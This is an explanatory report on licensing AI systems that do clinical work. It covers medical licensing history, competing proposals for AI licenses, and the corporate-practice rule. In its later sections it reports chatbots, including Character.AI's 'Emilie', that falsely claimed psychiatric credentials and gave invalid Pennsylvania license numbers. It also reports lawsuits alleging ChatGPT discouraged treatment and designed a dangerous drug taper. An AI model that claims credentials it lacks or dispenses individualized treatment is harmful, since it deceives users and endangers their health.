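# Professional Licensing as a Model for Holding Deployed AI Systems Accountable

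## What does a professional license do?

A professional license is a government's permission to do work that is illegal without it. In the United States, states usually issue these licenses. Physicians, nurses, therapists and lawyers need one, as do people in many occupations that carry less risk. In the health professions, a statute called a practice act defines the profession's work and reserves it for license holders. A state licensing board, usually made up mostly of members of the profession, admits and disciplines practitioners or advises the agency that does.

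Since 2025, physicians, think tanks and state officials have proposed something similar to professional licensing for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that do clinical work, and Utah has let AI renew prescriptions in pilot programs. Others think the idea is a mistake. The question is whether each part of licensing can serve the same purpose for an AI system, or the company that runs it, as it does for people. Medicine is the main test case because most of the proposals and evidence come from there. Law, finance and self-driving cars raise similar problems and help show whether an answer applies only to medicine.

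### One physician, from medical school to a complaint

A college graduate who wants to be a family doctor spends four years in medical school and earns an MD or a DO, the two American medical degrees. The degree does not entitle her to treat anyone. In most states, the practice act restricts a graduate without a license from even presenting herself to the public as a physician, according to *About Physician Licensure* by the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB). To get a license, she must also pass a national examination. Most MDs take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which all 50 state medical boards accept. They usually take its three parts in the second year of medical school, the fourth year, and the first year of residency, according to USMLE's *The Path to Licensure*.

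Residency is three to seven years of practice under supervision. The state board typically issues the resident a training permit that covers only her work inside the program. She gains independence in stages. The residency rules at Louisiana State University, in LSU GME's *III.D. Supervision* (2022), have a typical design. At first, a supervising physician must be physically present for the key parts of her encounters with patients. Once she has demonstrated enough skill, the supervisor may step back and remain available nearby.

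After at least one year of residency, or two or three in some states, a doctor can apply for a full license. Medical board staff verify her degree and training, check a national database for past discipline, and ask about criminal convictions, malpractice settlements and any health condition that might affect her work. The license covers the general practice of medicine and doesn't name a specialty, so the license alone would not bar a new family doctor from performing heart surgery.

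The procedures a doctor may perform are limited mainly by the hospital where she works. Before she can start, hospital staff confirm her qualifications and decide which procedures she may perform there. This process is called credentialing, and the permissions are called privileges. *Credentialing* (2022), a chapter in a clinical reference work, gives the example of a newly trained vascular surgeon, whom a colleague must observe for 5 to 15 cases. It also describes an operating-room nurse checking in the middle of the night whether a general surgeon has the privilege to repair an aortic aneurysm. Federal conditions for hospitals that take Medicare patients, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), require the medical staff to examine each candidate's credentials, set criteria for privileges and appraise members periodically.

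She renews her license every year or two, and nearly all states require proof of continuing education. Some years into her career, she mistakenly prescribes a tablet once a day for a patient who needs it once a week. The patient ends up in intensive care, and the family complains to the board.

The board first decides whether the alleged conduct could justify discipline. If so, according to the American Association for Physician Leadership, it notifies the physician and asks her and others, such as the hospital, for information. Some cases end in a settlement or a plan for correction, others in a formal hearing. FSMB's *About Physician Discipline* lists sanctions ranging from a reprimand, a fine or a compulsory course, through probation and the loss of prescribing rights, to suspension and revocation. If patients face immediate harm, the board can suspend her before it finishes investigating.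 She also cannot easily start again elsewhere, because FSMB's alert service tells other states where she holds a license within 24 hours of a disciplinary action.

### The five parts

Her career passes through five separate controls, and each raises its own difficulties once the practitioner is software.

- Admission is the decision to let someone begin. For physicians it rests on a degree, an examination, supervised training and a check of the applicant's past. The applicant carries the burden of proof.
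- Scope of practice is the range of tasks and patients, and the degree of independence, that a license allows. A physician's scope is nearly all of medicine. A nurse practitioner's is narrower, and in certain states it includes working under a physician.
- Supervision is the duty of a more fully licensed person to direct, review or answer for another's work. It lets people who are not yet fully competent treat real patients, which is the only way they can become competent.
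- Duty of care is the legal obligation to treat a patient with reasonable care. Courts judge whether a practitioner met it against the standard of care, meaning the conduct a reasonably careful practitioner would show.
- Discipline is the power to investigate a practitioner after admission and to restrict, suspend or end the right to practice. It can reach misconduct that never injured a patient, such as lying on a license application.

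Duty of care differs from the others because it comes mainly from negligence law, which courts apply without the licensing board. But boards also treat a failure to meet the standard of care as unprofessional conduct. Courts traditionally defined that standard by what doctors customarily do. The American Law Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose restatements of the law many courts follow. In 2024 it shifted its recommended test toward what *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (Aaron, Robertson, King and colleagues, 2025) describes as a more patient-centered idea of reasonable medical care. Under the new test, prevailing practice still counts but is no longer decisive on its own. States can choose whether to adopt the change.

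### Where the power comes from

The Constitution leaves the general power to protect health and safety to the states, and medical licensing is one use of that power, but for a long time the states barely used it. The historian James Mohr recounts in *Tell Me Mohr*, a book excerpt on the origins of licensing, that through the first two-thirds of the nineteenth century anyone could open a medical practice and take the title "Dr." Most physicians had trained as apprentices, and some had also attended a course or two of lectures at unregulated schools. Newspapers carried many advertisements for mail-order remedies, and even respectable doctors sold remedies of their own. The Neal Museum's *James Reeves and the Professionalization of Medicine* (2024) describes a member of West Virginia's medical society who sold "Todd's Antibilious Pills" until a complaint to the American Medical Association forced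 him out of the society in 1872. A diploma proved little, and in 1897 William Warren Potter's *Medical Education and State License Examinations* relayed a Minnesota colleague's verdict that the average medical college had been "only a diploma mill."

Mohr thinks legislators had good reason to hold back from licensing doctors. A licensing law needs some way to tell safe practitioners from unsafe ones, and on this account legislators did not have one. The formally educated doctors who lobbied for licensing could not show that their patients did better than anyone else's, and in the epidemics of the 1840s and 1850s the homeopaths, who gave highly diluted substances, had the better record.

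West Virginia created a Board of Health in 1881. Under its statute, as amended in 1882, a physician needed a diploma from a "reputable" medical college, ten years of practice in the state, or a passing grade on the board's examination. Practicing without the board's certificate was punishable by a fine of $50 to $500, up to a year in jail, or both. The law was lenient toward established doctors. The board certified 843 physicians in its first year, by the Neal Museum's count, most of them on the basis of a diploma or long practice. The 1880 census had found 939 physicians in the state.

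Frank Dent was one of the people it shut out. He had practiced in Newburg for six years, four years short of the exemption, and the board refused his diploma from a Cincinnati college of "eclectic" medicine, a rival tradition that favored herbal treatments. A court fined him $50. His lawyer argued that an established practice is property and that the state had taken it without due process of law.

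In *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld a medical licensing law challenged by Dent, a doctor who could have taken the state board's examination but never did. Justice Stephen Field reasoned that everyone may need a physician but "comparatively few can judge of the qualifications of learning and skill" that a physician has, so patients must rely on a license from a competent authority. States may set demanding conditions for a license, and may add new ones for practicing doctors as medical knowledge advances. The conditions must relate to the work and be attainable through reasonable study.

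Field's point about patients applies to software about as well as it does to people, since patients are no better able to judge an AI system than to judge a surgeon. The rest of the opinion assumes a human applicant. Field weighed the protection of patients against a citizen's right to follow a calling, and a state cannot require "reasonable study" of a computer program in the same sense as of a person. The case shows that states may license practitioners of medicine, but the court did not have to decide what counts as a practitioner.

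The decision also suited the doctors who had lobbied for the law, because it let them exclude competitors. Economists still disagree about how much licensing raises quality and how much it merely raises prices.

### The same wrong dose under other rules

People often use "licensed," "certified," "registered" and "approved" interchangeably, and the names of actual credentials add to the confusion. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) points out that a "certified nurse aide" generally cannot do the job in a nursing facility without the certificate, so the certificate is in substance a license. The family doctor's error, a weekly tablet prescribed daily, helps distinguish the terms.

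| Control | Before the error | After the error |
|---|---|---|
| License | The state bars anyone from prescribing who has not met its requirements. | The board can investigate the doctor and restrict or end her right to practice. |
| Certification | A state or private body tests those who volunteer and lets them use a title. Others may still do the work. | The certifying body can withdraw the title. The holder may go on working. |
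| Registration | The state records a name, an address and the services on offer, with no test of skill. | The state knows where to find the person. |
| Product approval | A regulator, for drugs and medical devices the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviews the product and its instructions before sale. | The regulator can act on the product or its label, but has no say over the doctor's right to practice. |
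| Lawsuit | Nobody checks anything, though the threat of paying damages may make the doctor more careful. | A court can order compensation for this patient. The doctor keeps her license. |

One prescription can involve nearly all of these at once. Most physicians hold a specialty certificate on top of the license, the drug has its own approval, and the patient can sue regardless of what the board decides. A lawsuit and a board case can end differently on the same facts. Insurers sometimes settle a malpractice claim without anyone determining fault, so FSMB warns against treating settlements as a measure of competence. Boards still use them as a signal, and some open an investigation once a doctor passes a set number of settlements.

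Licensing is the most restrictive way to regulate an occupation, so a state needs a reason to choose it. The National Governors Association cites four conditions that Nebraska sets for licensing. The work must be able to harm the public enough to justify restricting entry. Practitioners must be highly independent and hard to supervise closely. The state must be able to define the scope of practice clearly enough to distinguish it from those of other regulated professions. And the work must not consist mainly of tasks that ordinary people do for themselves.

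Software that decides on prescriptions could plausibly meet all four. A general-purpose chatbot that answers questions about chest pain as well as recipes and homework has trouble meeting the third. It arguably has trouble with the fourth as well, since families used home health manuals to treat themselves long before any state licensed doctors.

### When the practitioner is software

An AI model is a computer program whose behavior comes mostly from training on large amounts of data, whereas conventional software follows rules that programmers wrote. The models behind today's chatbots produce text, and the same model can draft a contract or suggest a dose of a drug. Patients usually encounter a model through a product, and different parties may build and deploy that product.

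A developer is a company that builds an AI model or a product based on it. A deployer is the company, clinic or hospital that provides the system to real users. One firm can be both, as when a company trains a model and offers it directly to the public. In health care, these roles are often split. For example, a service that renews prescriptions might involve two developers and one deployer. The first developer trains a general model and rents out access to it. The second writes the medical instructions, connects the model to pharmacy records, adds a check that blocks doses above a limit, and sells the resulting product. The deployer is a chain of clinics that buys the product and uses it for its patients.

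Suppose this service makes the family doctor's error and turns a weekly tablet into a daily one. The model may have misread the old prescription. The second company may have left that drug out of its dose check, or the clinic may have fed the system an outdated record. Or the first company may have updated its model the night before, causing a product that had handled the drug correctly for months to get it wrong, even though the clinic had changed nothing.

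If a clinician reviews every renewal, the board can still hold a license holder accountable. Accountability is harder to assign with autonomous clinical AI, which makes a care decision without a clinician reviewing that case first. One person, the family doctor, took the examination, wrote the prescription and could lose her license over it. In the renewal service, the first company controls the model, the second knows how the product performed in testing, and the clinic has the patients, so it is not obvious which of them, if any, is the practitioner.

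## Who would hold an AI system's license, and who would grant it?

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, a model that carries out a series of steps on its own, to answer its telephone line at night. The agent does triage, a job nurses used to do. It asks callers about their symptoms and tells them to call an ambulance, come in, or book an appointment. The hospital rents the underlying general model from one company, and a second company has retrained it on recordings of past calls. One night, a woman who is having a heart attack calls about jaw pain and nausea, and the agent advises her to see her doctor next week.

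The model company, the retraining company and the hospital all contributed to that advice. A legislature that wanted to require a license for such advice would have to decide what the license covers, who holds it and who grants it. These questions have been settled for physicians for more than a century, with the state licensing each physician to practice medicine, but the proposals for AI disagree on all three.

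In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra proposed licensing AI systems much as states license clinicians. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel took up the idea in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, published in the medical journal JAMA in April 2026, and asked Congress to create a federal office to run the licensing. Under the Cicero Institute's model state bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a company would hold the license. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI prescribe drugs. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of American physicians, opposes licensing AI as a physician.

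| Design | What the license covers | Who holds it | Who grants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital licensing board | Listed functions, for listed patients | The AI system, with companies and clinicians liable | A new federal board, or the FDA and state medical boards together |
| Office of Clinical AI Oversight | A defined scope in a particular setting | The AI system, with duties on the institution that deploys it | A new federal office, whose decisions bind the states |
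| AI Clinical Services Act | A clinical service | A company | A state licensing agency |
| Healthy Technology Act | Prescribing | The AI system | A state legislature and the FDA together |
| AMA policy | The practice of medicine | Physicians only | State medical boards, as now |

### Licensing the software

By 2025 the FDA had cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as software as a medical device, meaning software that is legally a medical device in itself. Most of them do one narrow job. Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, says in its summary of the Bressman proposal that this kind of review works best for a tool with a single manufacturer and a single task, such as classifying high-risk lung lesions. A generative model can interpret lab results, suggest antibiotic doses and answer patients' messages, and when several companies have contributed to it, none is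 clearly accountable to a regulator for the result.

The license that Bressman and colleagues propose would list the functions an AI system may perform, the patients it may serve and how independently it may act. They compare such a system most closely to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, who often works under a supervision or collaboration agreement. A hospital would then treat the system much as it treats a new surgeon. The hospital's AI governance committee would choose which licensed functions the system may perform there, track local results, and switch it off if those results fell short.

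Under the proposal, a new federal digital licensing board would ideally oversee all this. The proposal also includes a way to divide the work among existing bodies. The FDA would assess a system before it reached the market, so that a developer would not have to apply to 50 states. Selected health systems with expertise in AI would supervise its first use. State medical boards would handle continuing oversight and discipline, and a federal body would keep their standards consistent.

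This design suits the telephone agent in one respect, because the board can license the assembled product that callers speak to. After a complaint about the heart attack, the board could put the agent on probation, require a patch or revoke the license. But software can't attend a hearing or write its own patch, so some company has to answer for it. If the mistake came from the retraining, the retraining company can fix it. If it came from the general model, perhaps only the model company can, and that company may have thousands of other customers and little interest in one hospital's telephone line. Under the proposal, developers become liable as a system gains independence, but it is unclear which of the two developers would be liable here.

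The model company could also replace the model overnight, and it is unclear whether the agent would still be the one that earned the license. Bressman and colleagues propose that each system retake updated tests every year, so a change made soon after a test could go unchecked for most of a year unless the hospital's own monitoring caught it.

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel accept the basic design and think it matters most for systems that set their own goals, plan the steps and act without human supervision. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman described how it might work at a rural health center that has lost most or all of its physicians. After examinations and a period of supervised work at the center, the AI would receive a license for a defined scope there. It could, for example, interview patients and suggest what to do next, but any prescription would still need a clinician. The center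 would have to renew the license every year or two.

An Office of Clinical AI Oversight, within the Department of Health and Human Services, would decide whether a system was competent, and states would have to accept its findings. Developers' fees would fund the office. Medical specialty boards and the bodies that accredit residency programs and hospitals would help set its benchmarks. The plan needs a statute. Bergman pointed out that a president could not carry it out by executive order, because the power to override state law belongs to Congress.

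The main argument for a single national authority is that states would otherwise each set their own rules. States were considering more than 250 bills on the technology at the time of the institute's interview. Bressman expects this patchwork to grow as long as the FDA and Congress stay silent, and thinks either an expanded FDA or a new office could stop it. Until then, Bressman wants states to agree on common standards instead of letting developers set the terms.

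Bergman would have states leave competence to the federal office and keep control of scope of practice, supervision, enforcement, transparency and insurance coverage. This division is hard to maintain because a federal license for "a defined scope" already settles part of the scope of practice. Suppose the office found the telephone agent competent to triage callers alone, and a state then required a nurse to confirm each call. Congress would have to decide whether the federal license is only a minimum standard or a right to practice. If it is a minimum standard, the state's rule stands, and the company still faces up to 50 different sets of rules on what its product may do. If it is a right to practice, the state loses control of scope.

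The phrase "in that setting" may matter more to the hospital than the choice of federal agency. Bergman argues that clinical risk arises where a system is used, so reviewing the underlying model is not enough and hospitals should measure results on their own patients. The interview cites the Epic Sepsis Model, which is built into a widely used medical records system and predicts which patients will develop a life-threatening reaction to infection. Bergman takes it to show that a vendor's good reports do not guarantee good performance on another hospital's patients. On this view, the hospital could not excuse the heart attack with the model company's test scores. But local review is expensive. If 500 hospitals adopt the same agent, the federal office must either examine 500 deployments or license a type of setting, such as rural clinics, and lose some of the local evidence.

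The far narrower Healthy Technology Act would let AI systems prescribe drugs without human sign-off. Federal law lets pharmacies dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a "practitioner licensed by law." The bill would extend that phrase to an AI system if a state statute authorized the system to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized the system. The bill creates no board to investigate complaints and does not specify which company would answer for mistakes. It would apply to the telephone agent only if the agent prescribed drugs.

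### Licensing the company

The Cicero Institute, a free-market think tank, would have states license a business. Version 2.0 of its bill, dated August 17, 2026, creates a new type of health care provider, the AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider, defined as a "corporate or legal entity" that the state licenses to operate clinical AI services. Part of the reasoning is constitutional. *The AI Clinical Services Act*, a short brief from the institute with the same title as the bill, treats regulating computer code as a federal role and regulating the practice of medicine as a state one. On this view, a state can license the service without exceeding its authority. A state bill cannot settle how far this keeps the FDA out, because that is a question of federal law.

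The company would be the provider, and its license would be the one at stake. Each licensed company would also have a "designated responsible official" and a medical director, neither of whom would decide what happens to a particular patient. The official would receive legal papers and certify reports to the state, and that role alone would not make the official a practitioner. The medical director, who must be a physician licensed in the state, would oversee the service's scope, its safety protocols and its rules for passing patients to a human.

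The director of the state's occupational licensing agency would grant and revoke licenses, advised by a nine-member board. Four members would be licensed clinicians, one would represent the public, and four would come from fields such as health technology, AI, ethics and patient safety. The governor could remove any board member at any time. Physicians usually dominate the board that licenses physicians, but clinicians of all kinds would be a minority on this one. The board's powers would be mainly advisory, although two-thirds of its members would have to approve any rule that materially restricted what licensed companies may do.

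Drafts of the bill differ on who decides, so a legislator needs to check which one is under consideration. In the institute's short brief, the state's medical board verifies safety data before a company gains full access. Version 2.0 of the bill gives the final decision to the agency director. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an organization of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses, posted a version of the same bill, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, as a draft for its members to debate. That version also gives the director the final decision.

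The agency would have 30 days to check that an application is complete and 90 days from then to decide, a limit the institute calls a "shot clock." It is meant to stop officials from blocking a company by never answering. Ninety days is a short time to judge a kind of practitioner that state agencies have little experience judging, but the risk is reduced because the first decision would admit the company only to supervised practice. Every new company would start with a two-year provisional license in a regulatory sandbox, a program in which a state waives named rules for a company for a limited time while monitoring it. A full statewide license would come later.

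A company whose product already has FDA clearance for the use in question would be automatically eligible for one class of license. And under the ALEC draft, a state would have to license a company that holds an unrestricted authorization for similar services elsewhere, unless an exception applies, such as when the home state's rules protect patients materially less. If many states adopted the bill, a license in one could qualify a company for licenses in most of the others. The bill could then produce something like the national standard that Bergman's plan would get from Congress, but without Congress and with the first states to license a company doing most of the examining.

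The hospital's telephone agent clearly falls under the bill, which lists triage among clinical functions and counts inappropriate triage as an adverse event. Because no person confirms each call, the agent's operator needs a license whatever the caller's condition. The operator is probably the hospital, since it runs the telephone line. The model company would not need a license just for renting out a general model.

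After the heart attack, the state would know whom to investigate, which is an improvement on licensing the software alone. But the hospital cannot inspect the model, and it would need a contract to control when the model changes. The contract could require advance notice of updates and the right to keep an older version, but a small hospital has little power to negotiate such terms with a large AI company. If the retraining company ran the line as an outside service, it could be the operator instead of the hospital. The companies' contracts would then influence which of them the state regulates, and they might choose the one with the least to lose.

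### The bar on the corporate practice of medicine

Licensing a company breaks with an old rule. Many states prohibit the corporate practice of medicine, which means that an ordinary business corporation may not practice medicine or employ physicians to do so. Courts have reasoned mainly that a license depends on personal education, skill and character, which a corporation cannot have, and that a doctor who works for lay owners may come under pressure to put their profits ahead of her patients.

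The rule has many exceptions. States commonly exempt hospitals and physician-owned professional corporations. Investors also work within the rule by having physicians own the practice on paper while an investor-owned management company supplies the offices, staff and billing under a long contract. The physicians still make the medical decisions, at least formally.

The AMA wants a stricter rule. In June 2026 its House of Delegates, which sets its policy, resolved that licensed physicians should own, govern and clinically control physician practices, according to Memphis Medical News' *AMA Strengthens Opposition to Corporate Practice of Medicine* (2026). Marta Van Beek, an AMA trustee quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage*, said the aim was to keep medical decisions "in the hands of physicians rather than corporate interests."

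An autonomous AI service cannot easily use the investors' solution, because a management company may supply everything except clinical judgment, which is what the AI company sells. If a physician-owned practice nominally provided the service, its owner would be using her license to authorize decisions she never made. The Cicero Institute's bill therefore includes a limited waiver of the corporate practice rule.

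Licensing the company instead of an individual would remove a safeguard. A physician whose employer tells her to order needless tests can refuse, and she risks her own license if she complies, whereas a company that wants its software to order more tests can change the software's instructions. The bill tries to compensate by imposing a duty of loyalty on the company, forbidding it to steer patients for financial benefit, and banning commercial content from the interface. The medical director could also object, although the company appoints the medical director.

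The existing rule, however, does not constrain investors very well. When a management company pushes doctors to see too many patients, the medical board can discipline the doctors, but the management company has no license for it to revoke. A licensed AI company could at least lose its own license. The waiver seems defensible if a state is prepared to audit how a company instructs its software. Without such audits, the state would be exchanging a physician's power to refuse for a promise of loyalty.

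### The AMA's alternative

The AMA would reserve the role of practitioner for people. In June 2026, it announced that its delegates had adopted policies treating AI as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. In August, it released a framework on the physician's role, in which it insists that doctors remain central to patient care, Owens (2026) reported in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*.

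In November the AMA addressed licensing directly in a new policy. It titled its article on the policy "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI." In a press release, it described a clear line between AI as a tool to support health care and the practice of medicine.

In a March 2026 resolution, included in the papers for the June meeting, some members had asked the AMA to write model legislation to stop the FSMB from enabling independent licensure for AI "providers" (AMA, 2026). The FSMB is an odd target because it advises the state boards and issues no licenses, so a legislature could create an AI license without its help.

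The AMA's October 2026 framework for AI agents is harder to classify. Its central rule is that agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA*, a news item in the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review. Bressman and Bergman would agree with that rule. An AI system that has earned authority over a task has something close to a scope of practice.

Taken literally, a rule that AI cannot be licensed *as a physician* would still allow a separate AI license. Nurse practitioners hold licenses without being physicians, and the Cicero Institute's provider is likewise a new class. The June policy closes most of that gap, because a fully autonomous service is by definition a decision-maker.

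Under the AMA's position, the hospital's agent could question callers and suggest an answer, but clinicians under a physician's oversight would remain responsible for the decision. If the woman with jaw pain still got the wrong advice, the board would have a license holder to investigate. The hospital could also start without waiting for a new statute or agency.

Requiring close supervision of AI systems limits how much capacity they can add. Bergman argues that tools which merely make clinicians more productive cannot close a shortfall of tens of thousands of physicians, because the number of clinicians limits the gain and heavier patient loads worsen burnout. Only systems that handle a defined part of care with little or no supervision add capacity, on this view. The argument is strong for a clinic with no physicians left but weaker for a hospital that could still put a nurse on the line,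 and the AMA's policy does not distinguish between the two. The AMA's members would also have to compete with the systems that add capacity.

### Licensing engineers, auditors or frontier models

A license could also go to the people who build an AI system, even if they never meet a patient. In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk AI. He found it odd that governments license doctors and lawyers but not the people who build systems to assist or replace them. Licensing developers also answers the objection that software has no character or conscience, because the license holders would be people, who have both.

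The United States has tried licensing software engineers, with little success. Texas began in 1998. The Association for Computing Machinery, a leading society of computer scientists, opposed such licenses as premature, arguing that they would not make software more reliable. A national licensing exam in software engineering began in 2013, but only 81 people had taken it by the time its administrators dropped it after 2019. Few engineers had a reason to take it, because most states let engineers work for a manufacturer without a license. Public authorities also rarely require a licensed engineer's seal on software, though they do on the plans for a bridge.

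A legislature could give engineers a reason to get licensed by requiring a licensed engineer to sign off on clinical AI. But an engineer would find it hard to sign off honestly on the telephone agent. Hundreds of people may have worked on the general model, none of them chose the agent's answer about jaw pain, and the engineer who approved the retrained version may not have access to the original training data.

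A profession of AI auditors, with a legal monopoly on certain inspections, avoids some of this, since auditors answer for their examination and not for the design. Accounting is the obvious precedent. American public companies must have an independent accounting firm audit their books, and in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to register and inspect those firms. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it, and AI auditors whose clients choose and pay them would face the same temptation to go easy on a client. An auditor with access to all three organizations could tell the hospital whether its agent missed heart attacks in testing. But the auditor is not treating the callers, so the hospital would still need someone to answer for their care.

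Governments could instead license frontier models, the most capable general models at a given time. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license AI above a capability threshold and could withdraw the license. In 2026 the White House proposed reviewing powerful models that affect national security before their release, but the review would be voluntary, so it would not be a license. Even a compulsory version would cover only the first of the three organizations behind the telephone agent. A general model could pass every test of whether it helps with cyberattacks or weapons, and the retrained agent could still tell a woman having a heart attack to go back to bed.

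## Is a chatbot that gives professional advice already breaking licensing law?

A license for AI would require a new statute, but every state already prohibits practicing medicine without a license. In 2026 Pennsylvania's medical board used that prohibition against a chatbot company, and people who say ChatGPT harmed them or their families accused OpenAI, its maker, of the same offense. Whether the offense covers a chatbot depends on how a state defines the profession. It also depends on the First Amendment, because most chatbots only produce words.

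### The offense

Unlicensed practice usually has two elements: someone did work that the practice act reserves for license holders, and did so without a valid license. The work doesn't have to be bad, so a self-taught surgeon who removes an appendix perfectly has still committed the offense. Licensing is supposed to stop unqualified people before they hurt anyone, which it could not do if the state had to wait until a patient was injured.

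A licensing board can typically ask a court for an injunction to stop unlicensed practice, and a prosecutor can bring criminal charges. But patients generally cannot sue over the missing license alone. They have to attach it to another claim, such as negligence or a breach of consumer protection law, and show that they were harmed.

Practice acts commonly bar unlicensed people from claiming a professional title, such as by printing "MD" on a business card. They also bar them from doing the reserved work, such as treating a neighbor's infection with leftover antibiotics, even if they never claim to be doctors. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act bars anyone who isn't a medical doctor from practicing medicine and, separately, from holding themselves out as authorized to practice.

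A false title is easy to prove because an official can look up the license number. It is harder to prove that a chatbot did work reserved for license holders, because the definitions of that work are so broad. Pennsylvania defines medicine as the art and science of curing disease and preserving health, which, read literally, includes a grandmother's advice about a cold. Such advice isn't prosecuted, so the real limits come from courts and from officials' choices about whom to pursue. A company can fix a title problem by changing what its chatbot calls itself, but fixing a reserved-work problem may require changing what the product does.

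### Pennsylvania's case against Character Technologies

Character Technologies ran Character.AI, a platform where people talk to chatbot characters that other users designed. The platform had more than 20 million monthly users and 18 million characters. The Pennsylvania State Board of Medicine's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry," and picked a character named Emilie. The profile described Emilie as a doctor of psychiatry and the user as Emilie's patient.

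The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot, Emilie, brought up depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could assess whether medication might help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed to have attended medical school at Imperial College London and to have seven years of experience. When asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there and gave an invalid license number. By mid-April 2026, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

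The board sued on May 1, 2026. The suit relies on a decades-old practice act, not an AI statute, as the law firm Duane Morris pointed out in *No AI Law, No Problem*. The act lets the board seek an injunction without showing that anyone was individually injured, so one conversation started by a state employee could be enough. Kentucky had recently sued the same company, but that suit alleges harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026).

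The petition also treats the company as the practitioner, accusing it of practicing medicine by allowing a character that presents itself as a licensed doctor to talk with the public. The user who invented Emilie is not a defendant. The board does not have to argue that software is a person, because Pennsylvania's statutes generally count a corporation as one.

There is strong evidence that Emilie claimed a professional title, but weaker evidence that it practiced the profession. In the board's account, Emilie offered an assessment but never carried one out or recommended a drug. That may not matter much, because the act also forbids an "attempt to offer to practice."

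The board wants the court to order the company to stop practicing medicine unlawfully. The state is also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case is pending, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*. The National Law Review's *‘Emilie’ Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026) interprets the board's target as any character that purports to be a health care professional. An order that broad could also stop a user from acting out a hospital drama with a fictional surgeon.

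The company begins its defense with that kind of use, saying that its characters are fictional and meant for role-play and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. Part of its argument, as the law firm Dechert summarizes it, is that a user who has been told a conversation is fiction cannot reasonably rely on it. That would be a good defense in a fraud suit, where the plaintiff usually has to prove reliance, but it is weaker here because the board doesn't have to show that a user believed Emilie.

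The disclaimer matters more to whether Emilie claimed to be licensed at all. A television actor who says "I'm licensed in Pennsylvania" while playing a doctor has not claimed a license, because viewers know he is acting. Unlike those viewers, Emilie's user could describe his own depression and get an answer. When he stepped outside the story to ask about a license in his own state, the software gave him a license number. A court could reasonably find that this reply undid the disclaimer.

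Dechert reports that a bill passed by the New York Senate in May 2026 would stop chatbot operators from escaping liability by telling consumers that the system isn't human. Violations could cost up to $15,000 a day. The bill still needed the Assembly's approval when Dechert wrote.

The problem extends well beyond one company. A reporter at the news organization Spotlight PA listed ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots and tried to repeat the state's investigation, presenting made-up symptoms and asking for a diagnosis. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave false Pennsylvania license numbers when prompted. Five companies, then, had not blocked an output that should be fairly easy to block. The test doesn't measure how often ordinary users run into a fake doctor, because on some sites the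 reporter had to write the doctor's personality first.

Duane Morris noted in its account of the filing that no court had yet ruled on the allegations. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, but governments enforcing their regulatory powers are exempt, so the board's request for an injunction can probably continue.

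The larger difficulty is that the platform is changing hands. In December the company picked Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC to buy the app, the brand and the AI models (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The sale still faced a court hearing that month, The News International reported. Forty attorneys general had already warned the bankruptcy court that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary safety measures, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The practice act would also apply to the new owner, but the board might have to add that owner to the case or sue again.

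### The suits against OpenAI

The private suits against OpenAI are mainly about work reserved for licensed professionals. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court in July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and that he nearly died. He argues that ChatGPT had stopped providing information and started practicing medicine (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026). OpenAI responds that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals.

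In another California case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT practiced medicine without a license by designing a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A third suit alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on mental health treatment, and that a crisis followed (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, 2026).

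If the allegations are true, the epilepsy case looks the most like medical practice, because a tapering schedule tells one patient how much of one drug to take and when, as a neurologist would. OpenAI's answer about what ChatGPT is for does not fully address this, because a practice act that reserves treatment for physicians applies to people who treat patients, whatever they intended their service to be.

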